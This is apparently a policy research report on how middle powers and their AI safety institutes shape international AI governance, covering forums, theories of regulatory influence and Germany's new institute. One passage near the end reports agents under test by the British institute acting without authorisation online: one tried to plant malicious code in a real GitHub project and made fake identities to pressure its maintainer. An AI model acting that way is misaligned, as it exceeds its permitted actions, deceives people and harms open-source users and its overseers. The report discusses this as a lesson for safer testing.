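# Institutional capacity and the influence of middle powers in international AI safety governance

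## Which countries are middle powers in AI, and where are international AI rules made?

International AI safety governance consists of the tests, technical standards, scientific assessments and political declarations that governments use to try to limit the harm advanced AI systems could do across borders. Companies in the United States and China train almost all of the most capable models. Other countries buy, use and regulate those models, but each "must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Many of these countries also help to write the international texts. It is an open question how much influence they have, and how much that influence depends on having state bodies that can do the technical work. Answering it requires knowing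 which countries are middle powers and what the forums where they meet can decide.

### Two meanings of "middle power"

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what makes a state a middle power. Some look at military and material strength, others at regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, or how a state's own diplomats describe it. Writers on AI have used the term more narrowly. *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, uses it to mean "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes middle powers as advanced economies with no strong independent standing in AI. As a rough proxy, it uses the G20 members other than the US and China, with the UK clearly first among them.

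The proxy does not quite match the wording, because Singapore and Switzerland are advanced economies outside the G20, while India, Indonesia and South Africa belong to the G20 and usually count as developing countries. This matters little for Leicht, who is mainly concerned with the economic question of whether these states can secure chips, access to models and a share of AI-driven growth.

Schwab and colleagues classify countries by their position in the AI economy, regardless of wealth. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how others deploy models. A country hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model with at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold taken from California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025. They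 applied this threshold as of 30 July 2026, using published outside estimates of training compute. They left out a wealth test because it would have excluded countries whose rules matter. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

France and Canada are middle powers on both definitions, but they meet the second only because of its compute threshold. The French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, and the estimates put the training compute of both below the threshold of 10^26 operations. One larger training run could take either country out of the category, even if its ministries, market and diplomacy stayed the same. Compute is also only a proxy for capability, since a company that trains efficiently could reach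 the frontier while staying below the threshold.

The UK is hard to classify for a different reason. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is American. Leicht ranks the UK first among the middle powers, and Schwab and colleagues include it in their twenty jurisdictions. That classification holds if one goes by where parent companies are based, but not if one goes by where laboratories are based.

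Schwab and colleagues include Kenya and Nigeria in their sample of middle powers, but Leicht's definition excludes both because neither is an advanced economy or a G20 member. The wider definition covers states with very unequal means. Kenya had the lowest composite score in the sample, 3.42, and France had the highest, 8.15. The researchers based the score on economic weight, defence, resources and computing infrastructure, diplomacy, democratic and AI-governance institutions, and participation in international AI governance.

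That spread is an advantage for a study of institutions. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), also published by the Foundation for American Innovation, later defined middle powers as nations with "significant institutional and industrial capacity" but no ability to develop frontier AI. A study using that definition would include only countries with significant institutional capacity, so it could show little about how countries without it fare. In this report, a middle power is a country, or the EU, that hosts no frontier developer but carries weight as a market, a regional rule-maker or a diplomatic actor. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. This definition of a middle power is somewhat loose, because "carries weight" is a matter of judgement.

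### Where the rules take shape

Most international work on AI safety takes place in four settings, which differ considerably in who can take part and what they produce.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) works on testing AI models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. All but the US are among the twenty jurisdictions of Schwab and colleagues, and China is not a member. The Network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name in December 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. A country takes part through a safety institute or another office with a government mandate for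 the work, so a country with neither cannot take part. In joint testing exercises, several members design and run a test together to align their methods. Members also write guidance. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the first best-practice document, which is for third-party evaluators and covers the choice of benchmarks, the comparability of results, record-keeping, and elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Neither the exercises nor the guidance is binding on members or anyone else. In the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the founders described what they "intend" and "plan" to do, often adding "as appropriate".

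Standards bodies write documents that set shared terms, methods and requirements, such as how a company should manage the risks of its AI systems. The main international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which the standards organisations ISO and IEC have run jointly since 2017. A country takes part through its national standards body, the one organisation that represents it in ISO. That body can join as a participating member, which must vote and contribute to the work, or as an observing member, which may only follow and comment. Other organisations can see documents and contribute without a vote. ISO lists twenty-six of these at committee level, including the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) holds the secretariat. Other bodies, such as the International Telecommunication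 Union and the engineers' association IEEE, also write AI standards. A standard is voluntary when it is published, but a legislator, a regulator or a large customer can later require compliance with it. A country that shapes a clause in SC 42 may therefore be shaping a legal requirement that takes effect several years later, often in another country.

The AI summits are the most visible of the four. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Geneva will host the next in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The host chooses the guests and sets the agenda. Governments leave with a declaration, and companies sometimes add their own promises, such as the Frontier Safety Commitments in Seoul. These texts carry political weight but are not legally binding.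 The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, which both the US and China endorsed, uses the word "voluntary" ten times, for nearly every initiative that the signatories took note of. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many had hoped for "a credible path for middle powers to shape the AI era", but found the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

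Some declarations come from outside the series. In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency published on 9 November, policy makers, researchers and developers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common technical standards and evaluation tools are to support the framework, so building it will take the kind of work that safety institutes and standards committees do.

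The United Nations process includes every member state. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with non-military AI (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. The panel must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which means it can describe what researchers know about a risk but may not tell governments what to do about it.

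The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days a year for governments, companies, academics and civil society. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The session produced a summary in which its two co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". As listed on *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN's digital technology office, ODET, these are broad: AI holds promise if countries build capacity as well as access; divides in computing power and skills persist; human rights and children need protection; and no one can govern AI alone. For the second session, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs have the harder task of consulting governments and agreeing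 "common understandings" on priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, but they would not be binding, and the United Nations says explicitly that neither the panel nor the Dialogue regulates or enforces. At the same review, the Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue in their present form.

Outside these four settings, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it. Schwab and colleagues counted eleven states from outside the Council among its negotiators. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income OECD members; no African state took part. China gained a forum on its own soil in July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia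 commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The organization is less than five months old, too new to judge what its members can do with it. National law is the other source of binding rules, although most of the provisions on general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues found in middle powers are not binding.

### Who speaks for a country

Three kinds of state body do most of a government's technical work in these forums. The first is the AI safety institute, a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The British one is now called a "security" institute, France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, and in the EU an office of the European Commission does this work.

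A standards agency organises national experts and presents their positions in committees such as SC 42. This work can involve both private and public bodies. ANSI, which represents the US in ISO, is a private non-profit organisation, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes official guidance on measurement and testing. The Network based its own best-practice document partly on NIST's guidance.

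Public research centres supply the underlying science but usually have no vote or regulatory power of their own. One example is the UK's Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. According to the laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the centre's programme ranges from the scientific foundations of AI testing to helping companies try new ways of checking their systems.

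A country can also be represented by a person, either institutionally or individually. An institutional delegate speaks for an office, which can give instructions, lend staff and send a successor when the delegate leaves. Individual representation relies on an expert's own knowledge and reputation. Both forms were present on the panel that advised on an international scientific report on advanced AI, for which each country nominated a member. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists Canada's Chief Science Advisor, France's national coordinator for AI and the head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence as their countries' nominees, and university academics as the nominees of Brazil and Chile. A professor nominated by a government falls between the two forms, because the state chose the person but he or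 she need not speak for a public office. The UN panel is a clearer case of individual representation, since its members do not represent any country.

### Presence, signature and influence

A country can attend a meeting and endorse the resulting text without having changed a word of it. Presence means attendance or membership, and it is easy to count. There were 163 delegations in Geneva, and the Network has ten members. Signature means that a government has put its name to a text. The Indian foreign ministry's copy of the New Delhi declaration lists 89 names alphabetically, including Canada, Kenya and the US. A name there shows that a government found the text acceptable, but not who wrote it or who made concessions.

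Influence here means a change in a text, method or decision that can be traced to a country's input. Examples would be a clause that enters a draft after one delegation proposes it, or a joint test that the members redesign because one institute finds a flaw in the method.

Some cases come close to influence. Three institutes published papers on open problems in testing alongside the Network's 2026 guidance. Singapore's institute wrote about how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when time and computing power are short. These papers go well beyond presence, because anyone can see which institute argued what. They count as influence only if other members take up the advice, for example in the Network's next round of guidance.

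The definition is strict, so it will miss some influence. Officials who keep a clause out of a draft in a closed meeting may leave no public trace, and co-chairs' summaries seldom record which delegation an idea came from. So failing to find a country's influence is weaker evidence than finding it, especially in the UN talks and at the summits, where governments publish few drafts.

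## Why might a state institution give a country influence over international rules?

Research on who writes international rules predates rules on AI, and most of it concerns finance, data protection, industrial standards and farm trade. It offers several reasons to expect that a country's institutions affect its influence abroad. It covers the US and Europe far better than smaller countries, so only parts of it apply to most middle powers.

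### Regulators with a large market behind them

Scholars used to explain influence over international rules mainly by market size. Companies that want to sell in a large market follow its rules and often press their own governments to adopt similar ones. Bach and Newman (2007) argued that market size could not account for Europe's growing influence, which they attributed to the rise of stronger regulators within Europe. They had already set out the reasoning in detail in *Even Giants Need a Club* (2005).

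Bach and Newman define regulatory capacity as a jurisdiction's ability to write rules for its own market, check whether firms follow them and act against those that do not. It has three components. Expertise comes from trained staff, a budget and years of experience. Coherence means that one body has clear authority over a subject, so agencies do not compete to set policy. Sanctioning authority is the legal power to fine foreign firms, damage their reputation or shut them out of the market. Bach and Newman multiply the components, so a regulator that entirely lacks one has no capacity. For example, using invented scores out of ten, a regulator with 5 for each component has a capacity of 125, while one with 8 for expertise, 8 for coherence and 1 for sanctioning authority has a capacity of only 64.

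According to the theory, a government under pressure from another country changes its rules when it expects resistance to cost its economy more than adjustment would. The size of the other country's market determines how much the government's firms could lose, and that country's regulatory capacity determines how likely it is to notice and punish non-compliance. The expected cost of resisting is roughly the possible loss times that probability, so a country with a huge market but a weak regulator may put little pressure on anyone.

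Bach and Newman tested this on two transatlantic disputes. In securities regulation, the US spread its rules in the 1980s and early 1990s through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a regulator with wide powers. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading; by 1998, 83 of 97 did. Yet the US lead in market size was shrinking, from almost five times the size of the main European markets in 1983 to less than twice their size in 1991. Europe began to win concessions around 2002. The ratio had been steady at about two and a half for several years, but European countries had set up independent securities regulators and linked them in a common committee. US regulators then had to revise their own rules to meet European requirements for supervising financial conglomerates.

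Europe did better still in data privacy, although according to one estimate it had only about 13% of the world's online consumer sales in 2000, compared with about 73% for the US. A European directive of 1995 let regulators block transfers of personal data to countries with inadequate protection, while at least four US federal bodies claimed some authority over privacy. Nearly thirty countries on five continents adopted rules like the European ones. The US won a later dispute about airline passenger records, where its strong customs and aviation authorities could deny landing rights or fine an airline $6,000 per passenger. Europe agreed to hand over much of the data, though its privacy regulators won limits on what the airlines had to send.

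The passenger dispute is useful evidence because the two sides and the general subject stayed the same while the relevant capacity differed. But both sides had large markets, and Bach and Newman accept that only the US and the EU were then powerful enough to lead rival camps. The theory explains what good regulators can achieve with a large market, so among the middle powers of AI it fits the EU best. Even a flawless regulator in Singapore or Kenya would have little market access to withhold. A safety institute that tests models but cannot penalise anyone would have almost no capacity under this definition, however good its scientists were.

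### How well a national system fits the international one

Technical experts negotiate product standards in the committees of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where threats of market exclusion play little part. In *Setting International Standards*, Mattli and Büthe (2003) attribute influence in these committees to "institutional complementarity", the fit between a country's domestic institutions and the international one. A country has an advantage over others if its system for setting standards supplies what the international committee rewards. Mattli and Büthe call this advantage largely accidental. Many national systems took shape long before international standards mattered much, so nobody designed them to give a country international influence.

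According to *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010), countries have more influence in ISO and IEC committees when they get information early and present a single national position. The committees settle the scope of a standard before the details, so countries that get involved late can change little. The committees also try to accommodate each national member's technical objections, but a country has a weaker claim to this if its experts contradict one another. In Europe, each country usually has one main standards body, which passes news to firms and brings them to a common position. In the US, several hundred competing organisations write standards, and they tend to keep news about international drafts for their own members.

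Büthe and Mattli compared the two systems through 66 interviews and a survey in 2001 and 2002, which drew 1,385 responses from firms in the US, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which firms could affect a standard's content, 83% of European firms knew about forthcoming standards that concerned them, compared with fewer than 70% of American firms. The first proposals were also closer to what European firms already did. Asked to rate from one to five how often a new proposal differed from their current practice, American firms averaged 2.42 and European firms 2.06.

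The researchers then controlled for factors such as a firm's exports, switching costs and earlier committee work. A European firm was still about seven percentage points more likely than a similar American one to take part "often", and 11.5 points less likely to take part rarely or never. Firm size made no difference once the other factors were held constant. Few European or American firms often asked their government to intervene.

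In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli extended the research to accounting standards. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), their summary in The Regulatory Review, reports that American institutions were well organised for international rule-making in finance but not in product standards, and that the reverse was true of European institutions. American interests tended to prevail in finance and European interests in products. The comparison is stronger evidence than the product survey alone, because the US was equally rich and powerful in both fields.

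The evidence is limited for this question because the survey relied on firms' accounts of their own experience and did not trace particular clauses from proposal to finished standard. All five countries were also wealthy. Most of the successful national bodies were private, so the theory suggests that a well-coordinated national system brings influence whether or not the state runs it.

### What middle powers can do without a large market

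*Relocating Middle Powers* (Cooper, Higgott and Nossal, 1993) studies Australia and Canada, two countries that could rarely force others to do anything, and identifies middle powers by how they behave. *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model* (Efstathopoulos, 2018) summarises the strategies described in the earlier book as concentrating diplomats on a few subjects, building coalitions, and making up for limited resources through intellectual and entrepreneurial leadership. Intellectual leadership, which Woods (1993) calls "technical" in a review of the book, means supplying analysis that other governments need. Entrepreneurial leadership means gathering those governments around a proposal. The cases in *Relocating Middle Powers* include the founding of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War.

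The best-known case is the Cairns Group, a coalition of farm-exporting countries that Australia led in the Uruguay Round of world trade talks. *Middle power leadership and coalition building* (Higgott and Cooper, 1990) presents it as an unusual coalition that drew together countries from several regions over a single issue. The paper cites a series of studies by Australian state bodies. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics published detailed work on Japan's farm policies in 1981 and on the European Community's in 1985, before the Cairns Group first met in August 1986. In 1989 the foreign ministry added papers on measuring trade protection and using the measurements in negotiations.

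The group had assets besides Australia's economists. Morris, a diplomat responsible for agriculture, noted in 1999 that its fifteen members accounted for about 20% of world agricultural exports. An advocate of the market-size theory could attribute the group's influence to this joint share. *Australia and the Global Trade System* also describes "internecine battles" over policy within Australia's bureaucracy. These battles need not contradict the research on speaking with one voice, because Bach and Newman's idea of coherence requires only that one body can represent the country abroad, however much others disagree at home.

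Critics have objected that the behavioural definition is circular because it defines middle powers as the states that behave like middle powers. Efstathopoulos wants to add a requirement that such states succeed in getting the outcomes they seek. This would help to separate effective diplomacy from mere activity, but states without influence would no longer count as middle powers, so one could not ask why some middle powers have influence and others do not. Higgott (2026), one of the original authors, has also become more sceptical and writes that the picture of middle powers as "good international citizens" was always overstated. He still considers a state's diplomatic capability more important than its size.

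### From an early draft to a national rule

These studies suggest steps by which a safety institute or standards agency could change an international text. The first is noticing a draft while its scope is still open. An institution can pay someone to follow committee notices and tell the right colleagues about them. An individual expert can do equally well within a narrow field, and may hear even earlier if friends abroad are writing the draft, but will probably miss a relevant draft in a neighbouring committee.

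A country that has noticed a draft then needs evidence that others lack. ISO and IEC define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, and their committees can overrule an objection made without technical reasoning. A lone expert can compete on equal terms when the evidence is a mathematical result, a flaw in an argument or a review of published work. The sociologists Loya and Boli, whose theory Büthe and Mattli dispute, saw standard-setting as a search by scientists for the best technical solution. If they are right, the best argument should win regardless of who makes it. But some evidence is too expensive for one person to produce. Testing an advanced model can require computing power, engineers and the developer's permission, just as the Australian farm studies required a staff of economists.

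Drafting takes years, so it also helps to send the same people throughout. They know which compromises the committee has already made and which colleagues have doubts. ISO's procedures do not allow members to reopen settled points unless the whole draft fails, so a newcomer may raise a good argument too late. An individual may even have the advantage here, because a professor can stay with a subject for twenty years, while a ministry moves its officials every three. But professors retire, or can no longer pay for the travel. An institution can fund the work and train a successor, although it loses much of this benefit if it rotates its staff quickly.

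A delegate needs a mandate to accept or refuse a compromise. A delegate from a state institution can commit an agency to a shared test or maintain an objection on the country's behalf, while an expert serving in a personal capacity can only recommend. Lacking a mandate is a serious weakness in bargaining, but it may help in a scientific assessment, where colleagues could have more trust in a researcher who takes no instructions from a government. Mandates can also slow delegates down when they have to consult their capital about every change.

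The last step is to apply the resulting standard or test at home. Doing so reveals where it fails, which provides evidence for the next revision. Other governments also have more reason to listen to a delegation whose country carries out what it proposes. A country can still have influence without this step, since a clause it proposed remains in the text whether or not its own government follows it. Individual experts can do least here, because they can advise an agency or train its staff but cannot make it adopt a method.

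### What else could explain the same pattern?

Countries with strong institutions tend to be rich and well connected, and many have excellent universities. Someone relying on a simple count could easily credit an institute with influence that its country would have had anyway. Wealth is especially hard to separate from institutional capacity, because money pays for staff and computing power. The fairest comparison is between countries with similar incomes but different institutions, or between one country's results before and after it builds an institute.

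Alliances may also explain some of the European advantage in standard-setting that Mattli and Büthe attribute to well-organised national bodies. ISO gives each country one vote in the final stages, and European countries can agree on a position in their regional bodies beforehand and act as a bloc. Mattli and Büthe also describe a 1991 agreement between ISO and the European standards organisation CEN that lets a standard drafted by CEN become an international one without further technical discussion at ISO, if members of both organisations approve it.

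Influence could also lead a country to create an institution. Countries that already have a seat at important meetings may create an institute so that they have someone to send. In a related case from securities regulation, the US persuaded other countries to set up agencies modelled on the SEC, and the European agencies later helped Europe to resist American demands. The order of events can help show whether the institution or the influence came first. Bach and Newman predict that influence shifts some time after institutional reform. If a country's proposals regularly succeeded before it had an institute and no more often afterwards, the institute would explain little of the country's influence.

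The explanations make different predictions about AI governance:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional capacity | Countries gain influence some time after they build a capable body, and mainly in that body's field | Countries of similar wealth do equally well without one |
| Wealth | Richer countries have more influence in every forum | A poorer country with a strong institute outperforms richer ones |
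| Market size | Influence follows the number of customers that a country can close off to developers | Small markets regularly shape technical texts |
| Alliances | Proposals succeed when a bloc supports them, whoever wrote them | A country wins changes that its allies did not back |
| Language | Countries whose officials work easily in English shape more of the wording | Delegations with weaker English do equally well when they bring strong evidence |
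| Hosting | A country's influence peaks at the meeting it hosts, then fades | Its proposals keep succeeding at meetings elsewhere |
| Eminent scientists | Influence follows particular people when they move or retire | The country's influence survives their departure |
| Influence brings institutions | Countries shape texts first and create institutes later | Influence appears only after the institute opens |

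Several of these explanations can be true at once. A wealthy host with a famous scientist may use all three advantages through its safety institute. There are also few middle powers, so statistical comparisons are unlikely to separate the explanations cleanly. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more informative, such as a small country with a good institute or a large country without one.

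### How to trace influence

Text reuse is the most direct evidence of influence. A researcher takes a country's written proposal, looks for its distinctive phrases in later drafts and checks that the proposal came first. In the Uruguay Round, the US submitted a proposal on agriculture in July 1987 and the Cairns Group submitted its own in December, so wording common to both would more probably have come from the American text. Two delegations may also have copied the same earlier report, and a search for shared phrases will miss an idea that a committee adopted but completely reworded.

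For many standards bodies, outsiders cannot find out which organisations or people proposed a standard or helped to draft it. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards partly because so little public information exists. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation on ISO, introduces a new database about ISO's process, which may make some of this research easier. Even where the names are public, they may not show who had influence, because an editor may have spent months recording other people's compromises.

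A committee's chair can affect what it discusses and when, and the secretariat that supports the chair has some of the same power. Büthe and Mattli note that OECD members, most of them rich countries, fill the great majority of these posts. Counting chairs is therefore an easy way to see which countries had an opportunity to influence the work, but the count also partly reflects which countries could afford the staff.

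If one institute develops a way of testing models and others later use it, that is better evidence of a lasting effect than influence over the wording of a document. The others might have arrived at the same method independently, so it helps to know how much they had to give up to adopt it. Germany had long resisted banning insider trading, and a ban was hard to reconcile with the cross-shareholdings among its companies. Its 1994 ban is therefore more convincing evidence of outside pressure than a change that German firms already wanted would have been.

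Büthe and Mattli's survey suggests another measure, which is how closely a country's existing practice matches the first international draft. For AI, this would mean comparing an institute's published guidance with the earliest version of a joint test or standard. A close match could reveal influence from before formal negotiations began, but it could also be a coincidence, so the researcher would still need to ask the drafters where the idea came from. Testimony from another country's delegation is stronger evidence than an institute's account of its own success.

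## What resources, access and independence do national AI safety institutes have?

The UK and the US announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a study of these three by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who found that all were government bodies that recruited technical specialists and concentrated on the safety of the most advanced models. The institutes did research, helped to develop standards and brought governments together with companies and universities, but had very little regulatory authority.

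Governments that came later gave their institutes a wider range of homes:

| Country | Institute since | Place in government | Network member |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | Directorate of the science and technology ministry | Yes |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | Yes |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, at a public university | Yes |
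| Canada | November 2024 | Industry and science ministry | Yes |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public research centre | Yes |
| France | January 2025 | Several state bodies, coordinated from the prime minister's security secretariat | Yes |
| India | January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry, working through research institutions | No |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry and science department | Yes |
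| Germany | Decided June 2026 | Initial core in two federal offices | Only through the EU |

Kenya also belongs to the Network, and *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists it among the countries with comparable institutes. Such lists use the word "institute" loosely. In October 2024, Iyer counted seven jurisdictions with "some version" of an institute, including Canada and France, which didn't open theirs until later.

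Membership of the Network is also a poor measure of capacity, partly because a government can join before it has an institute. Australia helped to found the Network a year before its government announced an institute, while India has an institute but is not a member.

### Money and staff

The British institute is probably the largest. It calls itself the world's "largest and best-funded team" working on advanced AI risks, but the claim comes from its own job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, not an independent comparison. The 2025 to 2026 annual report of its ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), credits the institute with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, puts its early team at over 30 technical researchers. By then, the institute had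 also released free software for testing models and announced an office in Silicon Valley, close to the developers.

In October 2026 the UK government promised the institute an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a larger package that included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as a way to spread the economic benefits of AI, help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats. An institute funded alongside industrial policy may get money more easily, but it may also have to show that it helps the economy.

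Budget per head would be a more useful figure than the total budget, because testing takes computing power as well as salaries. An institute with a high figure can probably run large experiments, while one with a low figure may mostly write guidance and attend meetings. Calculating it requires an annual budget and a headcount for the same body in the same year. The British promise of £120 million doesn't provide an annual budget, since it would add £30 million a year if spread over four years but the full £120 million if spent in one. In Germany, the first staff belong to two older offices with many other duties, so any headcount would depend on whose working time was counted. The same difficulty arises in France and India, where several organisations share the work.

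Even institutes with enough money have trouble recruiting. Kore and Dhawan report that several have struggled to attract and keep technical staff because frontier developers pay far more. Some institutes have tried joint appointments with universities, rotating fellowships and sabbaticals for industry researchers. These arrangements bring in people a ministry could not otherwise afford, but fellows leave after a year or two, which puts the institutes at a disadvantage in long negotiations.

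### How a government gets to test an unreleased model

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but pre-release access lets an institute test it while the developer can still strengthen its safeguards or postpone the launch. Outside the EU, institutes have mostly obtained this access by asking developers for it.

The British arrangement began in 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, secured political commitments from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let the UK evaluate their models before release. Written agreements can then settle the details of cooperation, as with the memorandum of understanding on research that the AI Security Institute has signed with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do together but usually does not legally bind them to do it.

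Once a developer has provided a model, evaluators can run several kinds of test. Kore and Dhawan describe four:

- automated tests of what the model can do, especially in dangerous fields;
- red-teaming, in which specialists try to make it behave harmfully;
- studies of human uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model's help than without it;
- tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

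How much an institute can learn about a model depends on which versions it can test. Evaluators often reduce a model's safeguards and give it tools, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. An institute that could use only the public version would learn mostly about refusals. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who warn that small changes to an AI product can alter its behaviour unpredictably. An institute that tests an early version may therefore learn little about the one customers get, unless the developer also provides later versions.

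These agreements give the institute access to models it could not build, and give the developer an outside examination it can mention when it releases a model. But Wählisch points out that companies can cite government testing without disclosing what the testers found, how the company responded, or whether the testers thought the response was enough. The institute also has a reason to soften its criticism, because the developer could withhold the next model. Araujo, Fort and Guest had already raised the fear of "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to examine. They thought that being part of a government gave institutes some leverage over an unwilling company. That leverage is presumably greater for the British government than for the Kenyan government. Each additional government that wants early access also takes up the developer's staff time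 and adds a risk of leaks.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos turned this into a public issue in 2026. Germans debated whether attackers could use the model against the country's financial system, and Wählisch credits that debate with drawing wider attention to the plan for a German institute. In June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity after recent leaps in AI models. Drawing on earlier cyber crises, it argued that they were stronger working together. A government that can test such a model early has time to look for weaknesses in its banks and hospitals. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides which governments get early access, and a government without evaluators could do little with it.

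Evaluators also need to be able to contain the systems they test. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation by the British institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored what it did. Its own staff discovered the behaviour, published an account and set out to change their testing practices. Wählisch credits them for this and concludes that a new institute needs strict limits on outside access, continuous monitoring and an independent review of serious incidents. A small institute with a handful of engineers should be careful about which tests it takes on, since even the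 best-resourced institute made this mistake.

### Germany builds an institute

Germany was late to found an institute, although it had supported the idea since the 2024 Seoul summit, where governments stated their intention to develop and link such bodies. On 8 June 2026, its National Security Council decided to create the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The government wants the institute, modelled partly on its British counterpart, to provide scientific and technical expertise and help assess strategic risks.

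DE-AISI began as a "virtual" institution, without a permanent legal structure. Its core draws on the existing resources of two federal offices. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is responsible for cybersecurity, covers the "security" of advanced models. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, covers their "safety". By early August, this core was already at work and in contact with the French and British institutes and the EU's AI Office, a digital ministry spokesperson reportedly said. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August.

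DE-AISI went from decision to working core in only two months by borrowing staff from existing offices. The government has given it a purely non-regulatory mandate to evaluate models and cooperate with other scientists, while the AI Office and Germany's market surveillance authorities enforce the EU's AI Act. Interest groups have argued that the institute should be clearly separate from regulators such as BSI and BNetzA, because developers will cooperate more openly with a body that cannot punish them. But its staff currently come from those two regulators. BSI has said that DE-AISI will not carry out regulation or market surveillance, but a company that shares an unreleased model may still want to know whether the regulators will learn about it.

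The largest open question is what the institute should study. The National Security Council seems to have been thinking mainly of the cybersecurity challenges that advanced models pose for Germany. The digital ministry has since announced a second phase in which DE-AISI will cover more subjects and have more capacity. The institute is then meant to examine the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and to share security-relevant findings with business and civil society. That goes beyond the Seoul statement, which covered safety research, testing and guidance.

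Others in Germany would set the limits differently. Bitkom, the digital industry association, prefers a narrow research mandate on the systemic threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence see a much wider remit that includes privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing. Pralle and colleagues describe proposals between these two, under which the institute would write regular risk assessments for the whole government, evaluate frontier models, contribute to technical standards and work with partner institutes abroad. Besides cyberattacks, it would consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system.

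A narrower remit is better for international influence. A new institute with limited staff can become the best in the world at one kind of test, which gives other countries' evaluators a reason to ask for its advice. A wide remit would serve more of the German public, but it might leave the institute with only one or two specialists per subject and overlap with authorities that already work on privacy or employment.

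Legal form and pay are also unsettled, and they are connected. Pralle and colleagues make a case for a federally owned GmbH, a limited liability company. They discuss it together with pay and flexibility, which ministries often find hardest to offer to engineers whom private companies also want. A company would be further from ministers than a British-style directorate, but the government would still control its funding and could change its purpose.

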